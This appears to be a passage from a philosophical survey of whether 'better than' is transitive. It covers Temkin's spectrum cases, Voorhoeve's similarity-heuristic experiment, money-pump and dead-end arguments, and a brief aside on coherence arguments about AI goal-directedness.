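Most earlier experiments on similarity involved self-interested choices between gambles. Voorhoeve, Stefansson and Wallace (2018), in *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, tested whether people also use the heuristic in moral choices. They asked 82 subjects at University College London which of two groups of patients the National Health Service should treat. The patients were in their mid-thirties, and treatment would restore them to perfect health for the rest of a normal lifespan. The subjects saw how many people were in each group and how well off they would be without treatment, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). Each subject made sixteen choices, three times each. The researchers excluded three subjects who chose at least twice to help fewer people by a smaller amount, and analysed the other 79.

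Option A gives 48 people a gain of 0.05 each, and option B gives 27 people a gain of 0.09 each. The gains look similar but A helps noticeably more people, so the heuristic favours A. All the standard theories of distributive justice favour B, because it produces slightly more total well-being (2.43 against 2.40) and helps people who are worse off. Yet 58.2 per cent of subjects chose A over B at least two times out of three. One explained that A helped 21 more people and that the difference in severity was only 0.04.

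The next option, C, gives 19 people 0.13 each. Most subjects preferred B to C, but most also preferred C to A. This alone does not show that anyone was inconsistent, because majority preferences can form a cycle even if each person's preferences are transitive. Birnbaum's *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (2020) warns that older tests of transitivity can mislead when participants have different true preferences.

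The results for individuals are better evidence. Of the 79 subjects, 35.4 per cent had cycles of the kind the heuristic predicts, and only 5.1 per cent had other cycles. If the cycles were due only to random mistakes, the two kinds should be about equally common. Mistakes might be more frequent in close choices such as A against B, which could also produce more cycles of the predicted kind. But mistakes probably do not account for the whole difference, since similarity was the reason subjects gave most often in these choices. The heuristic described 41.8 per cent of subjects better than any of the other rules tested, such as always helping the worse off.

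Voorhoeve and colleagues acknowledge some limits. Nearly three-quarters of the subjects were students. The display showed the number of patients in much larger type than the health values, and it gave the start and end of each improvement but not its size, which may have made the gains look more alike. The subjects were choosing for other people, and none had to weigh the intensity of their own pain against its duration.

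Another difference matters more for Temkin's case. People who choose A over B go against both the total and the interests of the worse off, which is an independent reason to think the heuristic has misled them. In Temkin's series, a slightly milder pain that lasts twice as long involves almost twice as much pain in total. The heuristic therefore leads people to choose the option with less total pain, and that may still be the right answer.

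The heuristic may not be common enough to explain Temkin's results either. About two-fifths of the subjects used it, but Temkin estimates that over 95 per cent of his audiences preferred the shorter pain. Many audience members probably just thought that far more pain is worse. But Temkin's question might prompt the heuristic more strongly than the experiment did, since he tells people outright that the two pains are close in intensity.

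Voorhoeve objects that Temkin has neither described a clear case of the kind he needs nor given proper evidence of how people respond to one. The polls make it hard to deny that most people accept both of Temkin's general claims. But a proper test would need a description of each pain, a series that fits within a human life, and answers from the same people about every pair. Subjects in the patient experiment were asked about every pair in a short series, and a similar study of pains would help settle the question.

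### Which judgement is wrong?

Voorhoeve claims only that there is reason to suspect at least one judgement somewhere in the cycle. He does not say which judgement in the one-person case is mistaken, or even that one of the judgements about neighbouring pains must be wrong. His argument weakens Temkin's evidence, but it doesn't show how to rank the pains.

Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest a way to revise such preferences, using a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn. Alice wears a machine that gives her a constant electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week she may turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it down. Each increase seems worth the money, yet at the top she would give it all back to return to 0. Voorhoeve and Binmore advise her to compare each setting, together with the money that comes with it, with staying at 0. For each setting, she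 asks how much she would need to receive, or be willing to pay, to be indifferent between the two options. She then ranks the settings by these amounts.

A ranking by amounts of money must be transitive, so it can't show that betterness is transitive. But they also advise Alice to repeat the exercise from another baseline, such as setting 1,000, which is more informative. If the value of an option depends on what we compare it with, as Temkin thinks, the ranking may well change with the baseline. If it stays the same, that is some evidence against his view.

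The doubts about similarity also affect judgements that Voorhoeve wants to keep. Voorhoeve and colleagues discuss a survey of senior Canadian health professionals, most of whom would rather give 500 cancer patients twenty more years of life each than give 10,000 others one more year each, although the total is the same. They suggest that people may ignore the larger group because each of its members fares much the same either way, and that if so, we should discount such judgements. But the same explanation fits the judgement that saving one life is better than curing any number of headaches, which Aggregate Relevant Claims was supposed to accommodate.

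Voorhoeve can answer that his principle doesn't depend on that intuition alone. He thinks comparing claims one against one expresses respect for the separateness of persons. No similar rationale applies within a single life, because the same person would suffer the long, mild pain and escape the torture. This gives him a reason to try to justify the many-person intuition and to explain the one-person intuition as a bias. But it also means he cannot rely much on how many people share the verdict about headaches.

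### Arguments that do not rely on psychology

Other philosophers defend transitivity without claiming that people choose badly. Nebel adds three years of ecstasy to every life in his series of doubling pains, which begins with one year of agony. He supposes that the ecstasy is just enough to make the first life neither good nor bad, and invites anyone who disagrees to adjust the amount. The fourth life, with eight years of severe pain, is bad. The fifth is worse than the fourth, so it is bad too, and so on to the last. But if the first life is worse than the last, as people usually judge, then the first life is also bad, which contradicts the starting assumption.

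Nebel's argument relies on the principle that anything worse than something bad is itself bad, not on transitivity. Temkin could reject this principle because, if "bad" means worse than some neutral life, the principle is a special case of transitivity. Nebel replies that the way adjectives like "bad" work gives the principle independent support. For example, anyone taller than a tall person is tall by the same standard.

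In *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, Pummer (2017) reaches a similar result without any claims about what is good or bad. He begins with Temkin's premise that enough extra duration can always outweigh a slight drop in intensity, and argues that this should also hold when we compare both pains with a third. If some duration of one pain is worse than two years of torture, then some duration of a slightly milder pain should be too. Three years of torture are worse than two, so some duration of a slightly milder pain is also worse than two years of torture. Repeating this step leads, without transitivity, to the conclusion that most people reject, which is that some duration of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture.

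Temkin could say that duration matters less when one of the options is torture. But then there must be two pains of almost the same intensity, only one of which could be worse than two years of torture if it lasted long enough. So even someone who gives up transitivity has to accept that a tiny difference in intensity can matter enormously. This is a more serious problem for Temkin than the heuristic, because it arises however people make their choices. Pummer concludes that the series gives at most a weak reason to reject transitivity.

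Vagueness might explain why such a boundary seems incredible. In *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, Thomas (2021) says that one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and contains more pleasure in total. In a series of pleasures that double in length and become slightly less intense, each seems to outdo the one before. But the last is barely noticeable, so it doesn't outdo the first, which is ecstatic. "Outdoes" is clearly transitive, so some pleasure in the series must not outdo the one before it. We don't notice which, because "ecstatic" is vague and no step clearly crosses the boundary.

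"Better than" might be vague in a similar way. Temkin objects that spectrum arguments differ from ordinary puzzles about vagueness. A head gets steadily closer to being bald as hairs fall out. But in a series of pleasures, each option is supposed to be better than the last, yet the final one is not better than the first. The "outdoes" series has this feature too, and vagueness still explains it, so the objection does not hold in general. Thomas does not claim that vagueness explains every spectrum argument, and leaves open whether it gives the best account of pleasure.

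## What the dispute shows about coherent preferences

Temkin and Voorhoeve disagree about which outcomes are better, whereas many arguments for transitivity concern what a rational agent may prefer. These can differ, since a father may rationally prefer that his own child win a scholarship even if it would be impartially better for a needier child to win. So a cycle in reasonable preferences does not automatically show a cycle in betterness.

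The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou (2019) relies on this gap between rational preference and betterness. In *Better than*, she argues that even if some rational preferences were cyclic, we should still presume that "better than" is acyclic. She thinks that separating the two makes judgements about betterness more relevant to choice. This is plausible, since someone with cyclic preferences needs an acyclic standard to guide their choices.

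In a later chapter, *Instrumental Rationality Revamped* (2023), she distinguishes relational responses, such as preferring one option to another, from categorial ones, which place an option in a category such as "fine" or "terrible". In Quinn's puzzle, Alice may prefer each setting on the machine to the one below it because it comes with an extra $10,000. But if she also judges the low settings fine and the top ones terrible, she has a reason to stop early.

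This suggests a milder answer to the one-person case than Voorhoeve's. The preferences of Temkin's audiences could be cyclic and reasonable even if betterness is not cyclic. Temkin would probably resist this answer, because he explains "better" as what there is most reason to rank as more desirable. On that account, it is hard to see how betterness and rational preference could differ when the only thing at stake is one person's pain.

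### Dead ends

Voorhoeve values transitivity mainly because it lets our judgements about betterness guide our choices. Suppose a3 is better than a2, a2 better than a1, and a1 better than a3. A rule against choosing an option that is worse than another available option then forbids all three, a situation Voorhoeve calls a dead end.

If "better than" has no cycles, every finite set of options contains at least one that no other option in the set beats. Someone who starts with any option and keeps moving to a better one never returns to an earlier option, so they must eventually reach one that nothing beats. Conversely, the options in any cycle form a finite set in which every option is worse than some other. Acyclicity is therefore both necessary and sufficient for every finite set to contain an unbeaten option.

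The argument does not support full transitivity. When A is better than B and B is better than C, but A and C cannot be ranked, an agent can still choose A, since neither B nor C is better than A. This limitation barely weakens Voorhoeve's defence against Temkin, whose cases all contain cycles.

The restriction to finite sets also matters. If you could name any whole number of dollars and receive that amount, every choice would be worse than some other, yet nobody concludes that more money isn't better. Temkin could likewise argue that if every option in his series is worse than some other, this may show only that the agent is in an awkward situation, not that any of the judgements is false.

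Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that intransitive preferences can be rational. In his example, Fred can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or veal saltimbocca for $6. A difference of $2 hardly matters to him, but a difference of $4 does. Baumann gives spaghetti a taste advantage of 0.3 over pizza and a price disadvantage of 0.001, so Fred prefers spaghetti. He prefers veal to spaghetti by the same margin. But veal's taste advantage of 0.6 over pizza is smaller than pizza's price advantage of 0.799, so he prefers pizza to veal. Baumann argues that Fred is not irrational, because no option is best and rationality cannot require him to do the impossible.

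The example depends on the price figures, since doubling the price gap makes that gap 799 times as important. Someone who ignored small price differences would choose much the same way, so Voorhoeve could attribute Fred's cycle to the similarity heuristic.

Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, raises the problem of dead ends against Temkin. Someone who looks for an option that no other is better than will not find one in a cyclic series of pains, and so has no more reason to choose the mosquito bites than the torture, which Handfield rightly finds absurd.

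But there are other rules of choice. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes one that permits an option unless some rival is preferred both to that option and to everything that option is preferred to. This rule permits all three options in a three-option cycle, but it can be more selective in a long series. Suppose torture is preferable only to the next few severe pains, while the mosquito bites are preferable to torture and to all of those pains. The rule then forbids choosing torture.

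So an agent can accept a cycle and still have guidance about what to choose. But they must sometimes choose an option while judging another available option better. This is a serious problem because it weakens the link between judging something better and having reason to choose it.

### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that exploits cyclic preferences. In Gustafsson's example, a dean can offer a job candidate three contracts:

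| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | full professor | $5,000 |
| B | associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth a $500 cut in salary. But she prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more. She starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C. She pays another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has A again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

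According to Handfield, Temkin replies that the money-pump argument works only against people who consider each trade in isolation, which is a poor way to choose anyway because such people would never make a short-term sacrifice for a long-term gain. Voorhoeve is sympathetic to Temkin's conclusion that being vulnerable to a money pump is not enough to make someone irrational.

Foresight does defeat the simple version. Suppose the candidate knows that the dean will make exactly three offers. She can see that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave her with A and less money. She would rather keep C, so she refuses the second. She has paid $20, but for a contract she prefers to her original one.

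Gustafsson's best reply is to change the order of the offers. The candidate again starts with A and knows what is coming:

1. She can pay $20 to keep A, which ends the offers.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B at no cost, which also ends them.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C at no cost or keep A.

At the third offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first a choice between B and A minus $20. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays. She has then paid for a contract she already had and could have kept by refusing all three offers.

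Backward reasoning can be suspect because it may require people to trust that they will choose rationally later, even after they have chosen irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that this worry does not arise if backward reasoning always recommends a choice that ends the series, as it does here.

The candidate could still escape by resolving at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. Gustafsson objects that at the third offer she prefers C to A, so sticking to the plan means acting against her preference. If she changes her preferences to fit the plan, they are no longer cyclic. If she starts to care about the plan for its own sake, she is giving weight to a past decision whose purpose no longer applies.

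On Andreou's view, if the candidate judges some outcomes acceptable and others unacceptable, she may have a different reason to stop, one that her preferences between pairs do not capture. Whether Gustafsson's reply succeeds depends largely on his assumption that all-things-considered preferences already include everything the agent cares about.

He also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force someone into such a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely. Someone who sides with Baumann could blame the situation instead of the preferences. But Temkin's complaint about short-sightedness doesn't apply to Gustafsson's version, because the candidate loses money by looking ahead.

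Even if the money-pump argument succeeds, it shows only that cyclic preferences are irrational. Extending it to betterness requires the further premise that a rational agent may always prefer the better outcome. Given that premise, if betterness were cyclic, an agent could rationally have cyclic preferences, contradicting the argument's conclusion. Temkin's account of "better" comes close to supplying this premise, so he cannot easily avoid the argument by separating betterness from preference.

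### Completeness and continuity

Expected utility theory requires more than transitive preferences. Temkin also challenges two of its other axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers o1 to o2 and o2 to o3, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, that makes the agent indifferent between o2 for certain and a lottery that gives o1 with probability p and o3 otherwise.

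Voorhoeve does not think that rationality requires completeness, and he is sympathetic to Temkin's claim that we should not expect transitivity to hold when options are not fully comparable. This significant concession suggests that the general requirement is acyclicity, which is also all that the dead-end argument supports. Similarly, Gustafsson assumes completeness in his argument for full transitivity but not in his argument against cycles.

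Incompleteness, where some outcomes have no ranking relative to each other, could also help to answer Temkin. Handfield suggests that it may explain the apparent cycles. If even one neighbouring pair in a series of pains is unranked, the remaining judgements do not form a cycle.

Voorhoeve defends continuity. Temkin challenges it with an example from the philosopher Peter Vallentyne that involves three lives. The first is long and healthy with $1,000,001 a year, the second is the same but with one dollar less a year, and the third is short and poor. Continuity implies that some lottery between the first and third lives is exactly as good as getting the second for certain. Temkin denies that rationality could require anyone to risk a terrible life for an extra dollar a year.

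Voorhoeve's first defence is that risk can itself make an outcome worse. If the lottery causes anxiety, its good outcome is a long life with an extra dollar a year and a period of anxiety. This may be worse than the life with $1,000,000, in which case refusing the lottery is required, not just permissible.

His second defence is that the risk can be as small as we like, and that people's intuitions about tiny probabilities are unreliable. If the extra dollar a year is worth one unit of value, and the terrible life is ten billion units worse than the life with $1,000,000, the agent should be indifferent when the risk is about one in ten billion. Few people have a clear sense of how such a risk differs from no risk.

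The second defence is stronger, because the first does not apply to someone who feels no anxiety or never learns of the lottery. Gustafsson adds that someone who refuses the lottery at any odds would give up the extra dollar a year to remove a risk of one in a billion, one in a trillion, and so on without limit. He acknowledges that this is only "almost" a money pump, since the person gets something for the money.

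The two defences resemble Voorhoeve's answers to Temkin's spectrum cases. In one answer he redescribes the outcomes, and in the other he questions whether our intuitions are reliable.

### If any label is allowed

The main difficulty with redescribing outcomes is knowing when to stop. Baumann imagines Kurt, who prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana, even though he cares only about taste. Baumann defends Fred but considers Kurt irrational. Yet we could describe Kurt's preferences like this:

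- banana instead of apple > apple instead of banana
- apple instead of peach > peach instead of apple
- peach instead of banana > banana instead of peach

There are now six outcomes in three pairs that share no members, so transitivity does not constrain how the agent ranks the two outcomes in each pair. The same method works for larger sets if we label every option with the full list of alternatives and rank whichever one the agent chooses above the rest. Transitivity then rules out no pattern of choice.

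The same difficulty appears in debates about advanced AI. Some researchers have argued that highly capable systems must maximise expected utility, because otherwise they would follow strategies that do worse than others available to them. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, replies that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the system actually does and 0 to everything else. We therefore can't predict anything from the requirement unless we also assume something about what the system values. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid strategies that do worse than others available to them. Von Neumann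 and Morgenstern's theorem establishes only that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy certain axioms, including completeness. Money-pump arguments for those axioms need further assumptions. Thornley argues that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid every money pump for completeness if they never choose an option that they like less than one they previously turned down.

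Voorhoeve's safeguard is Broome's rule that the moral view being examined determines which labels are allowed. Kurt says that only taste matters, so under this rule he cannot appeal to what else was in the bowl. But someone with the same preferences could do so if they sincerely thought that a banana was worth more when the alternative was an apple.

The rule gives Aggregate Relevant Claims some content because the principle uses only two labels, relevant and irrelevant, so the same labelled outcome can appear in different feasible sets. Someone who chose *death (relevant)* over *considerable (relevant)* in one set and the reverse in another would violate the rule. A less restrained use of Voorhoeve's labelling method would not constrain choices in this way.

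Gustafsson proposes a stricter rule, that we should treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires us to be indifferent between them. He discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home. Staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when the alternative is Rome. Gustafsson thinks that a person may rationally care about being a coward, but not merely about which alternative was available. Under his rule, staying at home therefore counts as two different outcomes, one cowardly and one not.

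This rule would forbid valuing a banana more when the alternative is an apple, provided that rationality requires indifference to whether the alternative is an apple. But applying it requires knowing what people may reasonably care about. Gustafsson acknowledges that restrictions of this kind depart from purely formal decision theory. They also fit poorly with Voorhoeve's claim that rationality does not dictate what to value. Consistency rules out very little if an agent's own values determine the labels, and using an independent standard to rule out more means judging those values.

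In the one-person case, Temkin could say that the badness of a long, mild pain depends partly on whether the alternative is torture, and label the outcomes accordingly. With these labels, his judgements about pairs of pains would no longer conflict with transitivity, and Voorhoeve would not need the similarity heuristic to defend it. To reject these labels while keeping his own, Voorhoeve has to argue that the relevance of competing claims matters in a way that the comparison between two pains does not. He can appeal to the separateness of persons, but that is an argument about what matters morally, not about consistency.
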